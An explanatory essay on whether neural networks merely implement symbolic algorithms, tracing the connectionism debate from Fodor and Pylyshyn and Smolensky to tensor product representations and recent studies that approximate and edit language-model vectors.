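# Do neural networks merely implement symbolic algorithms, or do they work at an algorithmic level of their own?

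## What does it mean to say that a network merely implements a symbolic algorithm?

A symbolic algorithm is a procedure that works on discrete symbols, such as words, digits or logical letters, by rules that depend on how those symbols are arranged. Examples are long addition and the rule of logic that takes "A and B" and returns "A". An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units that pass numbers to each other, and nothing in its wiring looks like a word or a rule. Connectionism is the research programme that models thinking with such networks. When it revived in the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about what a successful network would show. Critics granted that networks might be useful as a way to implement, or physically carry out, the symbolic programs that psychologists already had. Many connectionists replied that their networks computed in their own way, which a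 symbolic program could describe only approximately.

The dispute matters again because neural networks now do well at language, mathematics and programming, the traditional domains of symbolic theories. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe a range of possibilities, from networks that simply implement traditional symbol systems to networks so different that cognitive theories should drop symbols altogether. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), one of whom took part in the original dispute, report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that symbolic structures closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models. Much of the old disagreement is about how much it matters that such a match is only approximate.

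A trained network might contain a precise algorithm, meaning a definite series of steps that someone could write down, without that algorithm manipulating symbols. For example, it might run an exact procedure made up entirely of arithmetic on quantities that have no everyday names.

### Units, weights and patterns

A unit holds one number, its activation. Connections link the units, and each connection has a strength, or weight, which is also a number. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the basic arithmetic: the influence of unit i on unit j is the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection from i to j. In the commonest type of network, unit j adds up these influences and puts the total through a non-linear function f:

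a_j = f(w_1j·a_1 + w_2j·a_2 + …)

Suppose two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 2 and −3. The third unit's total input is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the third unit's activation is 0.5. If the second unit's activation rises to 1, the total falls to −1 and the third unit's activation drops to zero.

The activations of a group of units form a list of numbers called an activation vector. The weights do the job that a program does in an ordinary computer, but a learning procedure sets them instead of a programmer. It runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are right. The designer decides what the input and output units stand for, but not what the hidden units between them represent, so researchers have to examine a trained network to find out.

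Many networks use distributed representations instead of giving each concept its own unit. Each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky's example is a 1986 model by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tense. It represented "go" as a large pattern over fine features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Speakers don't think about verbs in those terms. Smolensky distinguishes the conceptual level, a description in the concepts people use for a task (here the words "go" and "went"), from the subconceptual level, a description in finer numerical features.

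### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each component in a layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

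Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position it can draw on, which in a language model means the current one and those before it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives, and the shares add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to the shares and adds the result to the current position's stream. In "Ann dropped the cup because she tripped", a head at "she" might put most of its attention on "Ann" and so bring information about Ann to where it is needed. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to memory addressing in symbolic computers. Their comparison concerns what the architecture makes possible, not what a particular trained transformer does with it.

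The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of the older kind that works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix of weights to get the activations of a layer of hidden units, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the results by another matrix to produce a vector of the stream's length. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token.

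Because components add their outputs to the stream, a researcher can remove one contribution, or replace it with the contribution from a different input, and see how the prediction changes. Researchers use such experiments to identify circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections proposed as the cause of a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest subset responsible for the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the search for an algorithmic explanation as a separate phase from locating the circuit, since a list of the heads and units that matter does not explain the steps they carry out.

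### Marr's three levels

Much of the meaning of "implements" in this dispute comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he argued that understanding an information-processing machine requires accounts at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its input and output, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level covers how those representations and steps are physically realised.

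"Put a list of names in alphabetical order" describes a task at the computational level. One algorithm for it goes through the list repeatedly, swapping adjacent names that are out of order. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Either algorithm could be carried out by a silicon chip or by clerks sorting index cards.

We can sometimes predict a system's behavior at one level without knowing how the level below it works. *Marr's Three Levels* gives two examples: people can use classical genetics to predict how organisms inherit traits without knowing about DNA, and they can predict a computer's answer to an arithmetic problem without knowing about semiconductors. If a neural network "merely implements" a symbolic program, it relates to the program as semiconductors relate to arithmetic, so a psychologist needs to understand the program but not the network.

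### Broadbent against Rumelhart and McClelland

In 1985 McClelland and Rumelhart published a model of human memory built on distributed representations. The psychologist Donald Broadbent responded in *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's reply, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he conceded that the brain probably stores memories in a distributed way but denied that this had anything to do with psychology. He considered distribution a fact about physiology, at the implementational level, and placed psychological theory at the computational level, so he thought no psychological experiment could bear on whether memory is distributed. He added that distributed storage was equivalent to storing each memory in a separate place, since a system with separate places can compute anything a distributed system can.

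Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the middle of Marr's three levels, the algorithmic level, and argued that most psychological theories belong there. Their chief example was John Morton's logogen model of 1969, in which each word a person knows has a detector that collects evidence for that word. Theories of this kind describe representations and processes, and psychologists can test them with data on how long people take, which problems they find hard, and how their performance declines under noise. The distributed model was also a theory of representations and processes, so it competed with the logogen model.

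They also thought Broadbent's equivalence too weak to matter. Two sorting algorithms produce the same ordered list, yet the time one takes may grow exponentially with the length of the list, while the other's grows only log-linearly. Their identical output doesn't show which procedure a system uses. Similarly, two models can agree on a set of data without one being an implementation of the other. They may be rival sets of assumptions that happen to agree on those cases.

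Other colleagues had put the objection in terms of programming languages, and Rumelhart and McClelland took this version more seriously. A programmer writes compact, readable instructions in a high-level language such as Pascal, and a compiler translates them into assembly code, a low-level language close to the operations of the hardware. On this view, the logogen model may be like a Pascal program and the distributed model like its assembly code. If so, there would be little reason to bother with the distributed model, since the logogen model would be a shorter description of the same process.

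They replied that a Pascal program and its assembly code match only because a compiler produced one from the other. Code written directly in assembly has no guaranteed match in Pascal, and Pascal programs compile into only a small fraction of possible assembly programs. Science has no compiler to keep its higher-level and lower-level descriptions identical. The same is true of a network that has learned its weights from examples, since training doesn't start from a high-level program that the weights must match.

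This argument shows that a trained network need not run a symbolic program exactly. A given network still might, just as a programmer working in assembly might happen to write exactly the code that a Pascal compiler would have produced. We have to examine the network's internal workings to know whether it does.

Rumelhart and McClelland preferred to explain their view with an analogy from physics, which they credited to Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics and quantum field theory make the same predictions over much of their shared range, and the Newtonian theory is far easier to use because it treats objects as wholes. In some situations it fails, and physicists must use the lower-level theory. Rumelhart and McClelland regarded logogens, prototypes and similar constructs as approximations of this sort, which emerge from the interactions of a distributed system. The logogen model, for instance,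 requires a decision on whether a word has one detector or three, perhaps one each for reading, hearing and so on. A distributed model does not require this decision, because it can contain something that works like half a logogen.

The physics analogy also sets a high standard, because physicists can work out from the lower theory exactly when the higher one will fail. The 1985 reply offers the logogen illustration but no comparable derivation for memory.

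### What makes an architecture Classical

The fullest case for the critics came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, first set aside what they thought both sides shared. Connectionists and their opponents agree that the mind contains states that represent the world. For both, any level at which a system's states represent the world counts as a cognitive level. The disagreement concerns how the representations relate to one another. In a connectionist system, they argued, the only basic relation between two representations is that one causes or inhibits the other. What they call a Classical architecture also has relations of part and whole, and meets two conditions:

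1. Representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some are atomic and others are complex. The complex ones have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on their arrangement.
2. Processes are sensitive to structure. An operation applies to a representation because of its form, whatever its content. One that turns P&Q into P works on "A&B", and works equally on "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)", from which it derives "AvBvC" (v stands for "or").

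They illustrate the difference with two toy machines that infer "A" from "A&B". The connectionist machine is a diagram of labelled nodes in which exciting node 1, labelled "A&B", excites node 2, labelled "A". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains the expression "A", but nothing in node 1 means A. The node's label has parts, but it is a note for human readers, and the machine would run identically if someone erased or changed it. The Classical machine, however, would behave differently if someone changed the symbols on its tape.

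Spreading node 1 over a hundred units would not give it constituent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a representation has constituent structure only if its parts are themselves meaningful representations at the same level. The units that realise a pattern are at a lower level, so they are not its constituents, and a widely distributed pattern can still be atomic. They give a similar reply to the past-tense model's subconceptual features of sound. These finer features, they say, are still representations, and Classical theorists had analysed sounds into features for decades.

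They also take the symbol structures literally. Each must correspond to a physical structure, and the relation of part to whole must correspond to some physical relation. They sketch how such a mapping would work. Let F assign a physical state to each expression, and let R be a fixed physical relation. Then for any expressions P and Q,

F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q])

Applying the rule twice gives F[(A&B)&C] = R(R(F[A], F[B]), F[C]), so the same physical relation encodes "and" at every depth of nesting. The physical properties that encode the symbols' structure must also cause the system's behaviour. A system that contained well-formed expressions but operated without regard to their structure would not be Classical. A researcher's claim to have found symbols in a network can therefore be tested by experiment. If the claim is right, altering the parts of a supposed symbol should change the network's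 behaviour in the way the symbol's structure implies.

Under this definition, a Classical machine may run many operations at once. It need not contain written rules, because its designers can wire the whole program into the hardware, but the data structures on which the program works must be explicit. Finding no stored rules in a network is therefore not evidence against a Classical account.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism fails as a theory of cognition, mainly on the ground of systematicity (whoever can think "Ann saw Bill" can also think "Bill saw Ann"). But they did not object to networks as a theory of how brains implement a Classical architecture. They thought many of the supposed advantages of networks, such as parallel operation and resistance to damage, concerned implementation anyway. To test such claims, they suggested asking whether the same thing is true of an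 ordinary computer at its implementational level. The DEC VAX, for example, a common computer of the time, ran mostly serial programs, yet almost the entire machine was electrically active at once.

Connectionists normally say what their units or patterns represent, which makes their models theories of cognition by Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion. To accept the offer to treat their networks as implementations, they would have to describe these networks instead as machines that operate on symbol structures. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) repeats the advice that connectionists should give up on a theory at the cognitive level and supply the implementation of a Classical one.

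Chater and Oaksford (1990) traced this position to the belief that the cognitive level is autonomous, meaning that one can specify the cognitive program without regard to what runs it, just as one can understand a PROLOG program without knowing the software or hardware beneath it. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues that the computational architecture (the processors, the memory and their organisation) sits between algorithm and hardware. Hardware limits which architectures a system can support, and the architecture limits which algorithms it can run. For example, a system with no components that work as logic gates cannot be a standard digital computer. Whether a given network implements a Classical architecture therefore depends on facts about that network.

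### Smolensky's hypotheses

Paul Smolensky wanted to refuse the offer without throwing symbols away. His target was a hypothesis, numbered (4) in his paper, that he took to be the foundation of symbolic cognitive science. When novices solve a physics problem, they consciously follow stated rules one after another. According to (4), experts do much the same unconsciously: their minds interpret rules in sequence, and the symbols in the rules stand for the same concepts that people consciously use for the task. Smolensky calls whatever produces unconscious skill the intuitive processor. Perception, practised movement, fluent speech, and intuition in games and problem solving all fall to it. In place of (4) he proposed three hypotheses about this processor:

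- **8a.** Its state at any moment is a vector of numbers, one for each unit. A differential equation governs how the vector changes, and the numerical parameters in that equation, the connection weights, are its program.
- **8b.** The entities in it that stand for conscious concepts are complex patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
- **8c.** Complete, formal and precise descriptions of it are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, and not at the conceptual level.

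The argument for 8c depends on 8b. The model's equations exactly describe the simple interactions between single units, but patterns of activity, rather than single units, stand for concepts. No equation in the model directly describes how one pattern affects another. An analyst has to work that out from the units, and can usually do so only approximately, so the conceptual-level description will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

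Smolensky then states the implementational view as hypothesis (10), which he rejects. According to (10), valid connectionist models are merely implementations, on a kind of parallel hardware, of symbolic programs that give "exact and complete accounts of behavior at the conceptual level". This contradicts 8c, which denies that such accounts are available. Hypothesis (10) is compatible with 8a and 8b, because a network wired up to run a symbolic program would also be a system of numbers that change by an equation, and its symbols could well be patterns over many units. So the two positions differ only over 8c. Smolensky acknowledges that without 8c connectionism would be reduced to mere implementation, which he calls "a genuine defeat" for the research programme.

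Smolensky made the notion of implementation more exact in his reply to commentators. If a lower-level account μ (say, the equations of a network) implements a higher-level account M (say, a symbolic program), then any system that runs μ is guaranteed to have higher-level states that change exactly as M prescribes. If μ only refines M, then M holds approximately and in certain circumstances, and one can derive from μ why it holds there. Quantum theory refines Newtonian mechanics in this sense. Smolensky thinks a symbolic account of skilled thinking is similarly useful, even indispensable for explanation, but not literally true of the system.

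The words "generally" and "tractable" weaken 8c considerably. "Generally" allows exceptions, so one small network that provably runs a symbolic program would not refute the hypothesis. "Tractable" matters because a finite network always has some exact description in everyday terms, even if it is only a gigantic table that pairs every possible input with its output. Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields objected that a consistent mapping from patterns to concepts would make an exact conceptual account possible in principle. Smolensky replied that the account had to be usable for modelling, prediction and explanation, not just possible in principle. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Smolensky also acknowledged that the paper formulates the view and does not argue for its truth. He doubted (4) because AI programs built on it were brittle, experts could not put much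 of their knowledge into rules, and researchers had learned almost nothing about the brain from it.

Defenders of the Classical view can also explain imprecision. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that overt behaviour always results from an interaction between symbol manipulation and the physical medium that carries it out, so a symbolic theory can be right about the mind even when people stray from its predictions. The medium might plausibly supply the noise in a brain, but this explanation is less convincing for an artificial network. The computer performs the specified arithmetic almost perfectly, so a systematic departure from the proposed program must come from the weights, which supposedly implement that program.

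None of this covers conscious rule following. Smolensky acknowledges that a person working through a recipe or a textbook procedure behaves much like a symbolic program. He supposes that a network skilled in language could store a verbal rule as a stable pattern of activity, retrieve it and carry out the action it describes. He expects a conceptual-level description of that process to be reasonably precise. When William Bechtel worried that this would violate 8c, Smolensky answered that 8c applies only to the intuitive processor. Applying the hypothesis to an artificial network therefore requires saying what counts as intuitive there. The natural candidate is whatever the network computes without writing out intermediate steps.

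### Why mutual simulation settles nothing

The dispute is about more than whether networks and symbolic machines can simulate each other, since each can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate any network to any desired precision, and nearly all networks run as programs on digital computers. In the other direction, engineers can wire simple threshold units into a machine that does everything a Turing machine does, within the limits of finite hardware.

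Both sides of the dispute accept the facts but reject the conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves cite the wiring result because it shows that a network could implement a Classical architecture. It does not show whether a network that learned its weights from examples does so. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* describes a "virtual machine" defence of Classical theories, according to which the states of a continuous system map cleanly, at a higher level, onto the discrete states of a symbol processor. Such an organisation is possible, but someone still has to show that a particular system has it.

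Smolensky's own argument depends on what the symbols mean. A program that simulates a network trained on verbs manipulates symbols, but they stand for things like "the activation of unit 212 is 0.5" and "the weight from unit 212 to unit 40 is −3", not for "go" or "past tense". The program therefore violates the semantic half of hypothesis (4), and its existence doesn't support the claim that the network follows rules about verbs. Likewise, a rule-based program compiled for connectionist hardware remains a rule-based program, not the kind of system that hypotheses 8a to 8c describe. Smolensky called the choice between Turing machines and networks, taken purely as a matter of form, a "nonissue". He thought the question worth asking was whether the complete formal account of cognition lies at the conceptual or the subconceptual level.

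### Three views of what lies inside

Smolensky's 1988 paper states the implementational view as hypothesis (10) and the subsymbolic view as hypotheses (8a) to (8c). On the eliminative view, symbols have no place in the correct theory, even as an approximation. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use "Eliminativist" differently, for the denial that psychology needs representations at all.) The philosopher Stephen Stich argued for the eliminative view in his commentary on Smolensky, suggesting that symbolic theory might be abandoned like caloric, the fluid that physicists once took heat to be. Smolensky replied that the physics of molecules did away with the fluid but kept thermodynamics, which it explained and refined. Some readers took the 1988 paper to hold one of the two extreme views. David Touretzky read it as an eliminative manifesto, while another commentator, Hanson, called it a strong implementational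 view.

People who hold these views should expect different things when they open a trained network.

| View | What a researcher should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementational | Patterns that stand for symbols, with parts that stand for the symbols' parts. They cause the behaviour and change exactly as a symbolic program prescribes. | Systematic behaviour that the best symbolic program gets wrong and the weights explain |
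| Subsymbolic | Patterns that act roughly like symbols. A symbolic description works in some circumstances, and the exact account exists only in terms of units and weights. | Usable symbolic programs that match skilled processing exactly, in network after network |
| Eliminative | No patterns that play the part of symbols. Any resemblance to a symbolic program is a coincidence. | A symbolic description that reliably predicts what happens when someone alters the network's internal states |

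## Can a network hold symbol structures without storing separate symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical machine has a tape on which the expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A". A network has only vectors of activations, and it isn't obvious how one vector can hold a structure with parts. If a network represents "Ann saw Bill" by adding a vector for Ann to a vector for Bill, it gets the same total for "Bill saw Ann". The network therefore has to encode which item occupies which position, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

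Network designers could easily represent positions by setting aside separate units for each one. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of input units for each. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, called such pools registers, after the fixed storage slots of a digital computer. He thought them unnatural in a network because they don't represent position in a distributed way. He wanted to represent positions as patterns of activity too, so that every unit could help represent every constituent. His work on this began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

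### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Ann saw Bill", Ann fills the role of the one who sees and Bill fills the role of the one seen. (A full treatment would give the verb a role as well.) Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r, which gives a grid of products called the tensor product, f ⊗ r. It then adds up the grids for all the pairs:

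structure = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …

Suppose Ann is (1, 2), Bill is (3, 1), the seer role is (1, 1) and the seen role is (1, −1). Each grid then has two columns, one for each number in the role vector, and each column is the filler multiplied by that number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ seer | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Bill ⊗ seen | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Sum | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |

The network stores only the four numbers in the bottom row. Each combines a value for Ann with a value for Bill (4 = 1 + 3, 3 = 2 + 1, −2 = 1 − 3 and 1 = 2 − 1), so no unit represents only one of them.

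Both can still be recovered exactly, by a step called unbinding, which uses the dual of a role vector. Multiplying the dual by its own role vector, number by number, and adding the products gives 1. Doing the same with any other role vector gives 0. The dual of the seer role is (1/2, 1/2), since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The dual of the seen role is (1/2, −1/2). To unbind a role, the network weights the two columns by the two numbers in its dual and adds them:

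1/2 · (4, 3) + 1/2 · (−2, 1) = (1, 2), which is Ann

1/2 · (4, 3) − 1/2 · (−2, 1) = (3, 1), which is Bill

The other person's contribution cancels each time. The arithmetic consists of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding the results, so a single layer of ordinary connections can do it.

"Bill saw Ann" has the columns (4, 3) and (2, −1). Column 1 is the same as before because both role vectors start with 1, so that column is Ann plus Bill in both sentences. Column 2 holds all the information about who saw whom. A network can therefore turn "Ann saw Bill" into "Bill saw Ann" by reversing the sign of column 2, and this works for any two fillers. The operation depends on the form of the representation and not on its content, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of Classical processes, yet the network never recovers Ann or Bill.

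Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the seen role were (2, 2), the two columns would always be identical, each equal to the seer's vector plus twice the seen person's, and no weighting could separate the two people. A network needs at least n role units to have n independent roles, and the whole grid has as many units as the number of filler units times the number of role units. A structure can also fill a role in another structure, as "Ann saw Bill" does in "Carol thinks that Ann saw Bill", but this requires a larger grid.

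Another limit remains whichever vectors are chosen. If a network holds two sentences at once by adding their grids, it cannot distinguish "Ann saw Bill" plus "Carol saw Dan" from "Ann saw Dan" plus "Carol saw Bill", because both sums contain the same four pairs. Smolensky makes the same point about the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. To keep several facts apart, a network needs further roles that mark which fact each pair belongs to.

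### Can parts that are not there cause anything?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. Their main objection is that the network contains no tokens, or physical instances, of the symbols. Nobody can write down "Ann saw Bill" without writing down "Ann", so a Classical machine that stores the sentence also stores a token of the name, and that token can affect what the machine does next. The tensor product grid holds 4, 3, −2 and 1, and the vector (1, 2) is nowhere in it. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the supposed constituents exist only in a mathematician's description of the vector, so they can't cause anything and can't explain how the network behaves.

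They are right about what the example stores. But the four numbers depend partly on Ann. If Carol replaced Ann, the numbers would change and the unbinding layer would output Carol's vector. Unbinding also produces a real token of (1, 2) in the units that receive the result. It remains open whether a contribution to a sum can count as a cause when the network doesn't store it separately.

Smolensky did not claim that a network holds symbol structures in the Classical sense. His 1990 paper treats symbolic operations, such as taking the first item off a list, as "mathematical relations between patterns of activity" and not as steps the network carries out in sequence. In a later reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, he accepted that the network's own steps do not operate on the constituents, but argued that the constituents are indispensable for explaining what the network does. In the sign reversal,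 for example, the physical change is that two activations change sign. To explain why this swaps the two people, and why it works for any pair, we have to mention fillers and roles.

*Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) used the same absence of tokens to defend connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that connectionists must either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a Classical architecture. Guarini concluded that a tensor product network avoids both options, because it can represent both "Ann saw Bill" and "Bill saw Ann" without Classical constituents.

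Guarini also answered two further objections from Fodor and McLaughlin. One is that a vector has no unique decomposition. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers would mean that someone represented by (4, 3) saw someone represented by (−2, 1). Guarini replied that the network's wiring determines the decomposition, as it does in a Classical machine, which needs some mechanism to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In the example, the weights of 1/2 and −1/2 in the unbinding layer fix the decomposition. Researchers therefore can't identify the structure in a trained network from its activations alone, and must also find out what the later layers do with them.

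The other objection is that connectionism doesn't explain systematicity. A designer can wire a network to represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) if and only if it can represent bRa, but could equally wire it to represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. So, the objection goes, connectionism doesn't explain why the first two abilities go together. Guarini accepted this for networks in general but not for tensor product networks, because one that has Ann, Bill, the two roles and the binding mechanism can always form the grid for "Bill saw Ann". Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, noted that the objection requires systematicity to follow from the theory as a matter of law (nomological necessity). He wrote that if the analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any other existing connectionist system would do better than tensor product networks.

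### Concatenative and functional compositionality

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher van Gelder (1989) clarified the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. A scheme of representation is compositional if it builds complex expressions systematically out of a set of basic parts. In concatenative compositionality, every complex expression contains tokens of its parts, as "P&Q" contains "P". Merely functional compositionality requires only general and reliable processes for building an expression from its parts and for recovering the parts from the expression. Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered only concatenative schemes and had assumed that anything else must be unstructured.

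His example is Gödel numbering, which gives each logical formula its own whole number. If "~" (not) has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5, then "~P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers 3 and 5 as exponents, but neither digit appears in the numeral.

The four-number code for "Ann saw Bill" is functionally compositional in the same way. Multiplying and adding build it, the duals take it apart, and none of its units holds Ann. The code becomes concatenative if the seer role is (1, 0) and the seen role is (0, 1). Its columns are then (1, 2) for Ann and (3, 1) for Bill, so each name has its own units, just as each letter has its own pool in NETtalk. One layer of weights converts either code into the other without loss, so the two contain the same information and differ only in the axes used to represent it.

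How much this difference matters depends on what one takes the Classical claim to be. Van Gelder thought that a symbolic theorist who accepted a functional code as an implementation detail would concede too much, since Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on a symbol's physical parts to explain how it causes behaviour. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agreed that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but maintained that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky and van Gelder.

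A network that is not Classical could still be running a symbolic program. Smolensky's definition of implementation requires only that the higher-level states always change as the program prescribes, and does not mention tokens. A network that did all its processing through exact operations like the sign reversal would satisfy it, because the description "swap the seer and the seen" would always be correct. Smolensky avoided this result because he expected networks to work on tensor product codes by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, which discrete symbol manipulation could only approximate. He wrote that a network that merely implemented a symbolic system would be faster and tolerate more hardware faults but would be just as brittle. Van Gelder admitted that connectionists had hardly begun to devise processes for working on functional codes, and thought the best case for the Classical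 approach was that such processes might prove infeasible.

### A transformer with a program compiled into it

Smolensky and colleagues later built such processes by hand in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). They started from in-context learning, language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might show a sentence and a rearranged version of it, then give a new sentence to rearrange in the same way. A symbolic program can do this by identifying each word's role in the example and putting the new words into the corresponding roles.

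Smolensky and colleagues wrote programs of this kind in a language of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. They then built compilers that translate any such program into a transformer. Attention suits this because a head can check a condition by matching queries against keys and carry out the action by copying a value. The compilers set every weight, so the network runs its program exactly and nobody has to reverse-engineer it. They also showed that the language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform.

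This construction disproves the claim that a transformer cannot manipulate abstract symbols. It provides little evidence about how language models work, because training does not give a model a program to match, as Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out in 1985. Many settings of the weights may give the same answers, and training may not find the compiled one. McCoy and colleagues therefore treat the 2024 work as a theoretical demonstration of what transformers could do. The construction also gives researchers a specific mechanism to look for in trained models.

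### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Researchers first looked for such structures in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector as they go. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), McCoy, Smolensky and others trained recurrent networks on synthetic sequences and found that tensor products could closely approximate the vectors. They also studied models that encode sentences, and concluded from these that the training tasks then in use might not be enough to produce robust structure.

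In August 2026 McCoy and colleagues extended the method, now called DISCOVER, to language models. They record the vectors that a trained network produces for many inputs. They then train a separate model to reproduce these vectors, but this model can compute only one kind of formula:

vector = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

The researchers have to propose the roles themselves. Training then determines the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b. W and b are included in case the network lays out its code along unfamiliar axes. Finally, the researchers replace the network's own vectors with the model's and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

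The method can fail because the formula is very restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the code for QMZ, minus the code for QS, plus the code for VS, must equal the code for VMZ. Most functions that a network might learn would not have this property. Left-to-right positions approximated recurrent networks poorly when the task was to reverse a list of letters. Roles based on positions counted from both ends were at least 99.98% accurate in all ten training runs.

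McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, two of them transformers, on three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving lists of up to six letters. Roles defined by a letter's position from both ends of the list gave an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the other. Roles defined by a letter's neighbours did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the positional roles' success. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, a code with no positions worked well.

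In the seven language models, a newly trained decoder could recover much of a list or sentence from the vector at the full stop that followed it. The decoder did as well or better when given tensor product approximations of these vectors. For sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted the vectors much better than roles based on syntax. But the new decoder's success doesn't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

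McCoy and colleagues addressed that problem in a larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three grammatical transformations, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. They replaced the model's vectors for the input, except those for fixed template text, at all 25 layers. In the most accurate scheme, each token's vector encodes that token and every earlier one, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". With these replacements, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task.

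McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the parts of these codes affect behaviour. In the Ann and Bill example, this would mean subtracting the grid for Bill as the one seen and adding a grid for Carol in the same role. If Carol is (2, 2), the columns change from (4, 3) and (−2, 1) to (3, 4) and (−1, 0). All four numbers change, but unbinding still gives Ann as the seer and now gives Carol as the one seen. They made edits of this kind inside GPT-OSS. Changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Changing the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" made the model respond as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

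Editing only a token's own vectors worked almost as well for changing its filler, but not for changing its role. This suggests that the model spreads information about structure over many tokens.

These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's causal objection. They show that a constituent with no location of its own can make a difference to what a network does, and that a description in terms of fillers and roles predicts that difference. Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that only the activations are causes, but their objection would no longer imply that constituents are useless for explaining behaviour.

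A model could in principle have an unrelated vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". These vectors would be like the labelled nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's connectionist machine, where only the labels have parts. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when training the approximating model, then checked whether it could predict them. If the network's code for each combination were arbitrary, an input with three unseen combinations would leave three letters to place in three slots by guesswork, with a success rate of at most 1 in 6. Almost every network did much better than this. The exceptions were transformers trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

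McCoy and colleagues think that the networks are approximately symbolic, in line with Smolensky's position, which they call limitivism. They point out that edits succeeded only about 90% of the time, but this is weak evidence, because a slightly wrong guess about the roles would also make some edits fail. They also tested the vectors at the full stops after varied sentences. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's real vectors and 96% from the tensor product approximations, although it was trained only on the real ones. They infer that the approximation is a cleaner version of a structure that the model realises with noise. But the approximating model works from the sentence's actual words and positions, so it may be restoring details that the language model had lost. On either reading, the model's own vectors don't match the structure exactly.

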